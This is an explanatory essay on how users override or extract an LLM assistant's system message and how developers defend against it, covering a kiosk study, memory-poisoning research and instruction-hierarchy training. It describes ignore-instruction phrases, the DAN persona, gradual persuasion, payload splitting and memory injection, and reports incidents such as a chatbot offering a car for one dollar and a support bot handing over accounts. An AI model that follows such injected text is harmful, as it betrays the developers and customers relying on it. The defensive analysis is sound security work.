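# Defending an assistant's system message with reference keys, LLM evaluators and self-reminders

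## What a system message is and what it means to manipulate it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Companies build customer-service, shopping and search assistants on such models, often without retraining them. The developer writes instructions in ordinary language, and software puts them before every conversation. These instructions are called the system message, or in many sources the system prompt, and users do not see them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists output format, personality, content policies and safety countermeasures among the system message's uses, and reports that models often fail to resolve conflicts between the system message and the user's demands.

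*Detection and Defense Against Prominent Attacks on Preconditioned LLM-Integrated Virtual Assistants* (Chan, Yip and Esmradi, 2024) gives a simple example of a system message, which sets up a support agent for Microsoft's Xbox console. The message contains instructions to answer factually in a friendly, concise tone, and ends with the restriction "do not provide answers that are not related to Xbox". The agent should therefore help a customer whose controller will not connect, but refuse a request for a pasta recipe.

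### How software assembles the model's input

Write s for the system message, u₁ for the first user message, a₁ for the first reply, and so on. When the user sends message number t, the software joins everything so far into one sequence, the context:

cₜ = (s, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ)

The model then draws its reply from a probability distribution conditioned on that whole sequence:

aₜ ~ p( · | cₜ )

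It does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For a reply made of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on,

p(aₜ | cₜ) = p(w₁ | cₜ) × p(w₂ | cₜ, w₁) × p(w₃ | cₜ, w₁, w₂) × …

Suppose a customer asks the Xbox assistant about a controller and then asks for the recipe. The second reply depends on four pieces of text: the system message, the controller question, the answer to it, and the recipe request. The model receives all four as one document, with the system message first. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the system message as text that "may be higher-trust" than other input. The word "may" is apt because a model maker can try to train this extra trust into a model, but nothing in the formula above guarantees it.

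Two settings control how the model draws each token. The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the most likely tokens. Top-p restricts the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Chan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which leaves enough chance in each reply that the same message can get a refusal on one attempt and a recipe on the next.

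### What a user can and cannot change

An ordinary user can send messages and read replies, which NIST calls query access. They choose u, but they cannot change the model's weights or edit s, which is stored on the developer's side and inserted into the context again at every turn. An attack succeeds when the user finds a u that makes the off-task reply likely even though s remains unchanged at the start of the context.

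"Manipulating the system message" is thus shorthand for changing how the assistant behaves given the system message and the user's text. An attack typed into a chat erases nothing, although Chan and colleagues use the shorthand freely and write of an assistant that will "forget" its instructions. A developer who compares the stored system message with a backup copy will therefore find no difference, however far the attacker has taken the assistant off its task. The attack normally ends with the conversation, because the next one starts from s and a new u₁. It can still affect the next customer if they carry on in the same conversation, as on a shared kiosk.

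Attackers with a different kind of access do edit the system message itself. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a jailbreak bundle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that Check Point Research discovered. The bundle persistently modifies the agent's trusted instructions to insert advertisements for a third-party service, which the researchers call "prompt adware". Here the system message s has changed, and comparing it with a clean copy would reveal the change.

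When the user's text contradicts the system message s, the model may follow s only in part. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives a harmless example. When the system message allowed only French and the user allowed only English, the model followed the system message and wrote a long blog post in French. When the languages were swapped, it began with a long French passage and then drifted into English, so it fully obeyed neither the system message nor the user. Two prompts are too few to show how often this happens.

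*IHEval* (2025) measured the effect on a larger scale by testing whether models followed formatting rules. Models scored 83.5 when the rules were in the system message and 79.6 when an earlier exchange came between the rules and the current question. The score fell to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of that exchange contradicted the system message. These were plain contradictions about formatting, without the persuasion that attackers use. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review, cites several papers in which explicitly ranking instructions helps, and others in which models resolve conflicts with only moderate accuracy or even follow the lower-ranked instruction more reliably.

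### Override, extraction and jailbreaks

In an override attack, the user makes the assistant act against its system message, as when the Xbox agent writes out the pasta recipe. In an extraction attack, the user makes the assistant disclose its system message. A jailbreak targets the safety rules that the model's maker trained into the model, such as a refusal to explain how to build a weapon. A model without a system message still has these rules, so a user can try to jailbreak it even though there is nothing to override or extract.

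One message can do more than one of these. Weapon instructions from the Xbox assistant would break both the maker's rule and the developer's. The pasta recipe breaks only the developer's rule, and the maker's safety training doesn't help prevent it because the recipe is harmless.

Sources name these attacks inconsistently. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack that circumvents restrictions on a model's outputs, including restrictions set by system messages, so the pasta recipe request would qualify. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using his term when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He defines prompt injection as an attack that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model (definitions reproduced in Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking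 Definitions*). The recipe request would then be a prompt injection. But Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* also counts directly tricking a model into something embarrassing as jailbreaking, which could describe the recipe request too. Sorting attacks by what they target avoids this ambiguity.

The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1* records the best-known case of a user overriding a system message, from December 2023. A visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian dealership, got its ChatGPT-powered chatbot to agree with any statement and then to accept one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe, which Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* prices at $76,000. The chatbot called this a "legally binding offer".

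When users override a system message, the developer's losses depend on what the assistant can say and do. The mildest is ridicule, followed by higher computing bills. According to Fast Company, users of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus got past its shopping instructions in late 2025 and early 2026 and used the underlying model as a free general-purpose chatbot. The developer may also be legally liable for what the assistant says. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had made up, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Nobody had attacked that chatbot, so the ruling does not settle whether a company must honour a promise that a customer obtained by trickery.

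Manipulating an assistant can do even more harm when the assistant can act. The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta's own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) describes attackers who got Meta's support assistant to hand over other people's accounts, a flaw that Meta has since patched. The newspaper calls this prompt injection, but in the attack it describes, the assistant apparently failed to verify that the person asking owned the account. Conventional software could have checked ownership and blocked the transfer whatever the model wrote.

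Stories of this kind may be false or have more than one cause. Fast Company also looked into viral posts in which a McDonald's chatbot debugged code, and a source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of it. Chipotle said a similar post about its own chatbot was Photoshopped. When the delivery firm DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how bad the company was, DPD blamed a system update, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. The customer had asked for the poem, so user input and a faulty update may both have played a part.

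**Extraction.** Microsoft unveiled its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023. A day later, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to print its system message with a short typed request, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The text included the assistant's internal codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. An excerpt that Willison (2023) posted shows that the system message also instructed the assistant to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". A second student obtained the text using a different method, which made it unlikely that the model had invented it, and Microsoft then confirmed it was genuine. By the end of that week, Liu's first request had stopped working, but he had found another that worked.

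The leak did Microsoft little harm beyond some embarrassment. Other developers may have more to lose, because a good system message can reflect months of expert work, and NIST notes that companies can regard such texts as commercial secrets. Later attackers can also learn from a leaked system message exactly which rules they need to get around.

Researchers at Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, say they jailbroke Anthropic's assistant Claude by manipulating it into producing prohibited material, including instructions for explosives and malicious code. Dnevnik.hr's *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, a Croatian report that draws on The Verge, describes their method as gradual persuasion rather than direct commands. Such a jailbreak harms the model's maker first, but a developer whose branded assistant gives the answer shares the embarrassment and possibly the legal trouble.

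### Detection and prevention

A developer can respond to these attacks by detecting them or by preventing them. A detection method flags an attack that is under way or has succeeded. Prevention keeps the assistant on task, so that it refuses the recipe request whether or not anyone recognizes the request as an attack.

Detection alone doesn't stop an attack, so the developer must decide what happens after an alarm, such as withholding the reply, restarting the conversation or alerting staff. A detector that checks each message before the assistant answers can stop the harm, while one that runs every ten minutes may report a leak after the attacker has copied the text. With prevention alone, the assistant may refuse attacks without reporting them, so the developer may never learn that someone is trying or that one attempt in thirty gets through.

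Chan and colleagues propose two detectors and one preventive measure:

- With a reference key, the developer places a string in the system message, later asks the assistant to repeat it, and takes a wrong or missing answer as a sign of manipulation.
- An LLM evaluator is a second model call that rates how far the instruction the assistant is now following departs from the original system message, and a rating above a set threshold raises the alarm.
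- A self-reminder wraps each user message in text that restates the assistant's task, before the message reaches the model.

### Measuring success

Tests of such defences often use three measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

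Suppose that the Xbox assistant receives 1,000 messages in a week, 20 of them override attempts, and that a detector sorts them as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless messages | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The detector's recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%, but only 18 of its 67 alarms, about 27%, concern real attacks. Attacks are rare among ordinary customers' messages, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If each alarm ends the conversation, 49 people with honest questions don't get help.

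The attack success rate has to be counted separately from recall, because the two attacks that the detector missed may have failed, and some of the 18 that it caught may have succeeded before it flagged them. If 12 of the 20 attempts produce an off-topic answer with no defence in place, the attack success rate is 60%. If a self-reminder reduces that number to 3, the rate is 15%.

A low attack success rate can also mislead, because an attacker can try again. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams hid a secret string in a system message and defended it while other teams tried to extract it. Attackers succeeded in only 5,461 of 137,063 chats (4%), but they broke each of the 44 accepted defences at least once. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the probability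 of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers who learn from their failures should do better.

The organisers accepted only 44 of the 72 defences that teams submitted, after checking that each left the model useful for unrelated questions. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a defence which always answers "I cannot help with that" would be impenetrable. An Xbox assistant with this defence would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless to customers.

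## The kiosk study and the attacker it assumes

Chan and colleagues imagine their Xbox assistant on a self-service kiosk in a shop. A malicious visitor types messages that change how the assistant behaves and then walks away. Later customers ask about their consoles and get "manipulated responses". The three defences are meant to protect these customers.

Chan and colleagues built a working assistant for the hypothetical kiosk. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model now several generations old, and ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service with the temperature and top-p settings already given. They first attacked it with no defence, in four ways. They told it to ignore its instructions, asked it to play a character without restrictions, insisted that its refusals were bad answers, and split a forbidden request into smaller steps. All four attacks produced answers unrelated to Xbox.

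The exact success rate is unclear, because Chan and colleagues tried each attack five times but report only one label for the five attempts. Their table marks all four undefended attacks "Fail", evidently meaning that the assistant failed to resist them. Their written definition is the reverse, with "Success" meaning that every attack attempt succeeded. If "Fail" covers anything short of a perfect defence, an attack that succeeded only once in five attempts would also be marked "Fail".

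### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and who the attacker can harm. Chan and colleagues don't state one, but their scenario implies most of it.

The attacker wants the assistant to stop following its system message. In the tests, this meant getting an answer unrelated to Xbox, which is a weaker goal than the scenario requires. If the attacker gets a pasta recipe and leaves, the assistant may still correctly tell the next customer why a controller won't connect. To harm that customer, the attacker has to make the assistant wrong about Xbox, perhaps by having it send people to a fraudulent repair service, or make it abusive, as a role-play attack might. Chan and colleagues tested neither, and they never asked a manipulated assistant a second customer's question. They showed that visitors could override the system message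 for themselves and assumed that the effect would carry over to other people.

The attacker doesn't need to know much. The screen shows what the assistant is for, and prompts for the role-play attack were already on public websites. The attacker doesn't need the exact wording of the system message either, although Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who learns the reference key can get around that check.

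The attacker can only query the kiosk's assistant, as any customer can. They cannot alter what other customers type, and they have left by the time anyone else is harmed. If the kiosk doesn't ask customers to sign in, the shop also has no account to block.

The main victims are the later customers, who have no reason to suspect that a stranger influenced the answers on a shop's own machine. The shop and Microsoft suffer too, because customers will blame them for bad advice.

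Chan and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could get the kiosk to disclose its system message. In one figure caption, they credit the self-reminder with stopping an attacker from gaining "access to the system message", but every attack in their results was an attempt to get off-topic answers.

### Whether the next customer inherits the conversation

The attacker's text can affect the next customer only if the software includes it in that customer's context. Write u₁ to uₖ for the attacker's messages, a₁ to aₖ for the replies, and v₁ for the next customer's first message. If the kiosk continues the same conversation, the model receives

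(s, u₁, a₁, …, uₖ, aₖ, v₁)

If the kiosk starts a fresh conversation for each customer, which is known as session isolation, the model receives

(s, v₁)

The second context contains nothing the attacker typed, and the attacker hasn't changed the model's weights, so every possible reply has the same probability as if the attacker had never visited the shop. This is true however clever the attack was, and the software doesn't have to detect it. Chan and colleagues never discuss when the kiosk's conversation ends, although the harm to later customers depends on it.

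Their scenario is still possible, because an application can easily keep a conversation going. The sample program in Microsoft's *Work with chat completions models* lets the transcript grow until it approaches the model's limit, then deletes the oldest messages but always keeps the system message. The limit for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 4,096 tokens, according to Microsoft's *Work with text completions in Azure OpenAI*, and the program reserves 250 of these for the next reply. If a typical question and answer took 150 tokens, the attacker's last message would stay in the context for about 25 more exchanges. With the 32,768-token version of GPT-4, it would stay for more than 200.

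During that time, the transcript also contains the assistant's off-task replies, which may encourage more of them. Developers use this effect on purpose when they place sample exchanges before the real question to teach a model a particular behaviour, a technique Microsoft describes.

A kiosk also needs a way to tell when one customer has left and another has arrived. The kiosk mode in Microsoft's Edge browser has a timer that closes the browser after a period of inactivity. The default is five minutes in the version for public browsing. In the full-screen version, which displays a single site and would suit a shop assistant, the command-line default is zero, which turns the timer off. Even a five-minute timer doesn't help a customer who steps up one minute after the attacker leaves, and in a busy shop the timer might not run out all day. A shorter timer would end the sessions of honest customers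 who went to check a cable.

Closing the browser doesn't always end the conversation either. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface partly because it can manage conversation state, so an application only has to set a parameter to continue a conversation. If the kiosk's software reopened the old conversation after each restart, the attacker's messages would still be in it. The developer has to end the conversation wherever the software stores it. A visible "start again" button would also help customers who arrive before the timer runs out.

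### What a fresh conversation does not prevent

Session isolation doesn't prevent misuse within the attacker's own conversation. They can still use the assistant as a free general-purpose chatbot, or photograph an embarrassing answer and post it online. The one-dollar Chevrolet offer happened entirely within the visitor's own session. An attacker who extracts the system message can also keep a copy after the kiosk resets.

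A reset also doesn't undo what the assistant has done with tools. If the Xbox assistant could issue refunds or change the email address on a customer's account, an attacker's refund would remain in the shop's payment system after the conversation ended, and a changed address could still lock the real owner out. As with Meta's support assistant, the developer would need ordinary software to check such requests.

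So for a plain question-and-answer kiosk, starting each session afresh removes the main harm in Chan and colleagues' scenario more reliably than any defence that depends on the model's behaviour. Detection and prevention are still useful, but mainly for limiting what attackers can do in their own sessions.

### Assistants with long-term memory

A fresh conversation protects the next user only if nothing else carries over. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) lists three kinds of stored state that can carry an attack into a later request: session context, memory, and reusable skills, which are procedures that an assistant saves for later tasks. Clearing the kiosk conversation removes the session context but leaves memory and skills in place, and skills were the most vulnerable of the three overall.

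Many newer assistants have a long-term memory, in which the software saves facts and preferences from one conversation for use in the next. If M is the saved text that the software retrieves, the model's context at the start of a new conversation is (s, M, v₁). An attacker who gets text into M can influence that conversation even though the transcript is empty. Anyone looking for the cause of the model's behavior has to read the memory as well as the system message.

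Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often such an attack works from start to finish. Their attacker is a third party who controls a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The attack succeeds if the assistant saves a false memory about the user, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. For GPT-5.5, with false memories about preferences and beliefs and later questions on a related topic, the rates for these three stages were 99.8%, 92% and 54%. Multiplying them gives a rough overall rate of

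0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

Pulipaka and colleagues found an overall rate of 41.0% to 73.9% across the six models tested when the later question was related to the false memory. When the question was unrelated, the rate was at most 1%, mostly because the software seldom retrieved the memory. The danger is therefore concentrated in topics the attacker chose.

The surrounding software also makes a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 setups saved these false memories at a rate of 64.2%, which fell to 13.6% when a separate program selected what to save.

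Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested whether the effect fades. They ran five models in Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant that adds the contents of a memory file to its system message. The attacker again works through material that the assistant reads, and is absent afterwards. Stored text led to the attacker's intended action in 8.3% of 36 memory tasks with GPT-5.4 and in 52.8% with Qwen3, the lowest and highest rates. The rates did not decline steadily over five new sessions. The file had not changed, and resetting the chat history removed no part of the attack.

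These figures may overstate the risk in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues repeated the same relevant request in all five sessions, whereas real users move between topics. Nanobot also introduces its memory file with an instruction to apply saved preferences as "standing instructions, no confirmation needed", which makes the models more likely to follow them. When Xu and colleagues repeated the memory tests in another agent program, Hermes, the rate fell to 27.8% for Qwen3 and 2.8% for GPT-5.4.

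In both studies, the victim is the person whose own assistant read the tampered material. The kiosk scenario requires one user's text to reach another user, so the two must share a memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this case. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send messages and read replies, and the agent saves everyone's past interactions in one memory bank. In the medical example, a patient asks for their prescription and the agent looks up someone else's. The attacker got 98.2% of the malicious records into memory on average, and 76.8% of the attacks then worked. The study used agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes its test conditions as largely idealised.

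Shared assistants in group workspaces have the same weakness. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that current models have no mechanism for separating one user's interactions from another's.

Users can even affect each other by accident. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital employee who tells a shared assistant that "last year" means the past twelve months. A colleague who later asks about "last year", meaning the calendar year, gets a wrong count. Yang and colleagues ran each later request twice, with and without the earlier user's interaction in the shared state, and found that harmless interactions changed 57% to 71% of the results. They had chosen pairs of requests that were likely to interfere, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. The kiosk study made no such comparison. Chan and colleagues could have asked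 the same controller question with and without the attacker's messages in the context, and counted how often the answer got worse.

The obvious remedy is to give each user a separate memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work that traced leaks between users to a shared memory from which the software retrieved other people's entries. Separation is harder on a kiosk without sign-in, because a memory tied to the machine combines every customer's entries as if they came from one person. Some developers will also want to share memory so that an assistant can reuse a solution it found for someone else. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes such a system, which keeps reusable experience apart from personal preferences. The paper recommends that real deployments obtain consent and guard against unintended sharing.

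### Adding a warning to the system message

A developer might try to protect the memory by adding a warning to the system message. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain instruction not to form memories from outside content, and a version they had improved by automated search. They also let the attacker adapt to the improved version. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the assistant saved a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters.

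| Model | No warning | Plain warning | Improved warning | Improved warning, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 |

The plain warning stopped the attack completely on Gemini but hardly affected either GPT model, so a developer who tested it only on Gemini would badly misjudge its value on other models. Better wording helped every model that was still vulnerable, but on Kimi most of the benefit disappeared once the attacker adapted. With either warning, the assistants still saved memories when users directly asked them to.

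Xu and colleagues tried a general caution about stored information and got similarly uneven results. The attack success rate on memory tasks fell from 11.1% to zero for GLM-5 and from 22.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Claude's score on legitimate work also dropped, from 87.9 to 78.6. For Qwen3 the attack success rate rose from 52.8% to 72.2%, or from 19 to 26 of the 36 tasks. Chance may explain some of that increase, but the caution didn't help.

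Where the caution worked, it kept the attacker's text from being stored. It made little difference to whether a model acted on text already in storage. Xu and colleagues suggest adding controls that don't rely on the model following a warning, such as quarantining new memories and letting the agent send data only to approved addresses.

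## How user input overrides a system message

Chan and colleagues group the attacks on their kiosk into three types: instructions to ignore earlier text, role-play personas, and persuasion over several turns. Each type adds different text to the context, so a detector that catches one can miss another.

### Instructions to ignore earlier text

Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied this attack in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), which Chan and colleagues cite. The attacker writes that the earlier instructions no longer apply, then gives a new task. On the kiosk, the context would contain the developer's rule to answer only Xbox questions, followed by a visitor's request to drop that rule and write out a recipe, and the assistant can't obey both.

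The model follows the user's input over the system message because its developer trained it to do what users ask. *Robustness via Referencing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to both models' strong tendency to follow instructions and their inability to tell an application's original instruction from one that an attacker has inserted.

They also measured how much the ignoring phrase itself contributes. They took 208 tasks, inserted a simple unrelated question into the text that the model was supposed to process, and counted how often the reply answered it. With no defence and only the question inserted, three small open models from 2024 answered it 47% to 50% of the time. Putting an ignoring phrase in front of the question raised this to between 64% and 66%, so most of the weakness was present without the phrase. Text suggesting that the assistant had already finished its original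 task raised the rate further, to between 68% and 86%. All these figures include partial overrides, in which the model answered the question but also did the original task.

The ignoring phrase is easy to detect because it usually appears in the same message as the new task, and the developer's software can check that message before the model answers. But a filter that looks for the phrase will miss a bare request for a recipe, which might work half the time on models like these. It may also flag a customer who types "ignore my last question, it's the other controller". The software can also check the reply, because a recipe from an Xbox assistant is plainly off topic.

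### Role-play personas

In a role-play attack, the user describes a character and asks the assistant to become it. The message typically includes rules for how the character answers, and sometimes a fictional setting in which those rules make sense. Chan and colleagues used DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of the assistant's restrictions.

The Xbox system message, which begins "You are an Xbox customer support agent", also sets the assistant's task by describing a character. A user who describes a different character is giving the kind of instruction that the model has learned to obey. Refusing all role-play would be a poor solution, since a parent may reasonably want the setup steps in a pirate's voice for a child.

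Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) give the best early description of these prompts in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They collected 76 prompts from a public website, Jailbreak Chat, and dropped two that needed manual editing for each task. They tested the rest on an undefended ChatGPT and discarded those that succeeded 20% of the time or less, which left 58. Combined with ten harmful requests, these prompts succeeded in 67.21% of attempts on average against a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

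Of the 58 prompts, 57 used a persona exempt from the usual rules, and 16 of those added a fictional scenario. Longer prompts generally succeeded more often, which Xie and colleagues attribute to their having more room for detailed instructions and persuasion. A warning tone, which 26 prompts used, had little or no effect. The same was true of asking for two answers side by side, one normal and one unrestricted. The 28 prompts that told the model to leave out ethical remarks did somewhat better than the others.

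These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they were limited even in 2023 because Xie and colleagues removed the weakest prompts before the analysis. The 67% figure therefore overstates how well a typical prompt from the website worked. It is also impossible to tell whether the discarded prompts used personas as often. Only one of the remaining prompts had no persona, so any comparison between prompts with and without one depends on that single case. Length may matter only because longer prompts combine more techniques. The prompts were also jailbreaks, so their success rates don't carry over to a persona used only to get a recipe.

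A persona is often visible in both the message and the reply. The message tends to be long and describe a character, and in the example Xie and colleagues give, every answer has to start with the character's name. Length alone is a poor warning sign, because customers also paste long error logs into support chats. The detector has to distinguish a character who is supposed to be exempt from the developer's rules, such as DAN, from one who isn't, such as the pirate.

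### Gradual persuasion

Chan and colleagues tested two forms of gradual persuasion. In follow-up pressure, the visitor responds to a refusal by insisting that it was a bad answer. In payload splitting, the visitor breaks a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless or nearly harmless. For example, a visitor might ask which Xbox games involve cooking, then what goes into a dish in one of them, then how to make it at home. The first question is on topic, and each later one strays only a little further.

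These attacks add the assistant's own replies to the context as well as the user's text. After an Xbox assistant has answered two questions about food, the context contains examples of it discussing food. Chan and colleagues attribute the effect to self-attention, which weights each part of the context by its relevance. This explains how earlier turns can influence a reply, but not why the influence favours the attacker. Training probably explains more of the effect. A helpful assistant should correct itself when a customer says an answer was wrong, and a complaint about a refusal looks much like a complaint about a mistake.

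To test the effect of earlier turns, Mu and colleagues wrote 504 test cases containing 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either role-play or translation, meant to draw the model away from its system message. The examples were generally more distracting as separate turns, each with a user request and an assistant reply, than inside one long message. More turns also made the test harder. This result comes from a single fine-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers wrote the assistant's earlier replies into the transcript themselves, whereas a kiosk visitor would have to get the assistant to produce them.

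A user may also contradict the system message once or keep doing so. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tests both cases, one with a conflict only in the first turn, to see whether the model recovers, and the other with a conflict in every turn. Follow-up pressure resembles the second case. The first case matters when the next customer at a kiosk continues the same conversation, because the attacker has left and the assistant has to recover without help.

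Gradual persuasion is the hardest of these attacks to detect from individual messages, because honest customers also type "bad answer" when a suggested fix doesn't work. A detector has to check several turns together to find the suspicious pattern, in which the assistant refuses a request, the user complains, and the assistant then answers the request. This takes more computation, and the pattern may not be complete until the assistant has already given the answer.

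### Training models to rank instructions

Since the kiosk study, model makers have increasingly trained models to give the system message priority over the user. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) set out OpenAI's approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argue that models are vulnerable because they often give a developer's text and a stranger's text the same priority. They compare this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. They propose ranking the system message first, the user's messages second, and material from tools, such as web pages, last.

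The model should still follow a user's instruction when it fits the system message. If a user asks a car dealer's chatbot to use Spanish, it should comply. If a user tells it to become a gardening helper or to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the instruction where possible and otherwise refuse. Wallace and colleagues call the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and generate training examples for each.

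For aligned instructions, the procedure is as follows:

1. A language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish.
2. It splits the request into its parts: write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines.
3. The researchers place the parts at different levels, for instance the poem in the system message and the language in the user message.
4. They train the model to give the reply it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

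For misaligned instructions, the researchers want the opposite result:

1. A language model writes a system message containing a rule, such as never giving legal advice.
2. It writes user messages that try to trick the assistant into breaking the rule.
3. The researchers obtain a target reply, which is either what the model would have said if it had never received the user's instruction, or a reply that keeps the rule. To find the latter, they sample many replies and check them with a separate model call. Where no useful reply is possible, the target is a refusal.
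4. They train the model to produce the target while the attack remains in the context.

When u is the attack in the earlier notation, training the model to reply as it would have without the attack pushes p(a | s, u) towards p(a | s). If this training succeeds completely, the attack has no effect on the reply, but an attack unlike those in training may still work.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Chan and colleagues used, one with the hierarchy examples and one without. The version trained with them was more robust on all the main tests, by as much as 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks was more than 30% higher, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message instead of training the model on it worked much less well.

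The trained model also refused more harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke this error. One used innocent requests that looked like jailbreaks, and the other used basic questions about the system message. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

### What the ranking does and does not settle

OpenAI has since added a separate level for developer messages. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the December 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The order is now system, developer, user, tool, with OpenAI's own instructions at the top. The Xbox instructions would go in the developer message and rank second, still above anything a customer types.

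Guo and colleagues define the ranking with sets. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any replies in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model should follow a request for controller help in Spanish, because many replies would satisfy both the developer and the user. But no reply to a request for a pasta recipe would satisfy both, because the developer has forbidden off-topic answers, so the model should disregard that request.

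If the developer had written only "You are an Xbox customer support agent", however, a recipe would break no explicit rule, and the formula would arguably allow it. Wallace and colleagues would still want a refusal, because they count unrelated requests as misaligned, such as a user asking the car dealer's chatbot to explain the Navier–Stokes equation. A developer who wants the assistant to refuse off-topic requests should therefore say so explicitly, as Chan and colleagues did.

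The formula also treats everything a role asks for as one set. If a customer asks for controller help and a recipe in the same message, no permitted reply satisfies both requests, so the formula, taken literally, would discard the controller question too. A sensible assistant would still answer that question. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one message can contain several instructions, and criticises existing schemes for assigning trust through a few role labels fixed during training.

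Role labels also can't separate the kiosk's attacker from the next customer, since the model receives both people's text as user messages. Guo and colleagues checked replies with a prompt that included a rule for conflicts between instructions of equal rank, under which the later one wins. That rule would help if the next customer contradicted the attacker. But if the attacker had told the assistant to recommend a particular repair shop, a question about a broken controller wouldn't contradict that instruction. Unless the developer's text rules out the recommendation, a model could follow the ranking perfectly and still pass it on.

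### How well models keep to a system message

Testing whether a system message outranks user input is hard because models often don't follow one instruction over the other. *Security Steerability is All You Need* (2025) gives the example of a system message that requires every reply to name the capital of France and a user who asks for the capital of Belgium. In its experiments, models tended to satisfy all the requests or none of them, and neither outcome shows which instruction had priority. Better tests use instructions that a model can't satisfy together.

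*IHEval* uses 3,538 examples to compare each model's scores on the same kinds of task with and without conflicting instructions. Of the 13 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, GPT-4o handled conflicts best, but its average score still fell from 91.9 to 70.0. Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o without conflicts, at 92.3, but fell to 14.0 with them, so being good at following instructions evidently doesn't make a model good at deciding which ones take priority.

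The averages include instructions hidden in tool results, but the gap is just as large where only the user's request conflicts with the system message. When the system message set an extraction task, such as listing the verbs in the user's text, and the user asked for something else, GPT-4o scored 77.2 and Llama scored zero. *IHEval* suggests that OpenAI's hierarchy training explains GPT-4o's lead.

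*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that six models had trouble even with simple formatting conflicts. The models favoured certain kinds of constraint whether the system message or the user had asked for them. A model may therefore follow a rule in a system message because it tends to follow rules of that kind anyway. A developer has to swap the two instructions to find out, as in the French and English example earlier. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also calls the boundary between system and user "brittle", but it cites Geng and colleagues and *IHEval* as evidence, so it adds little independent support.

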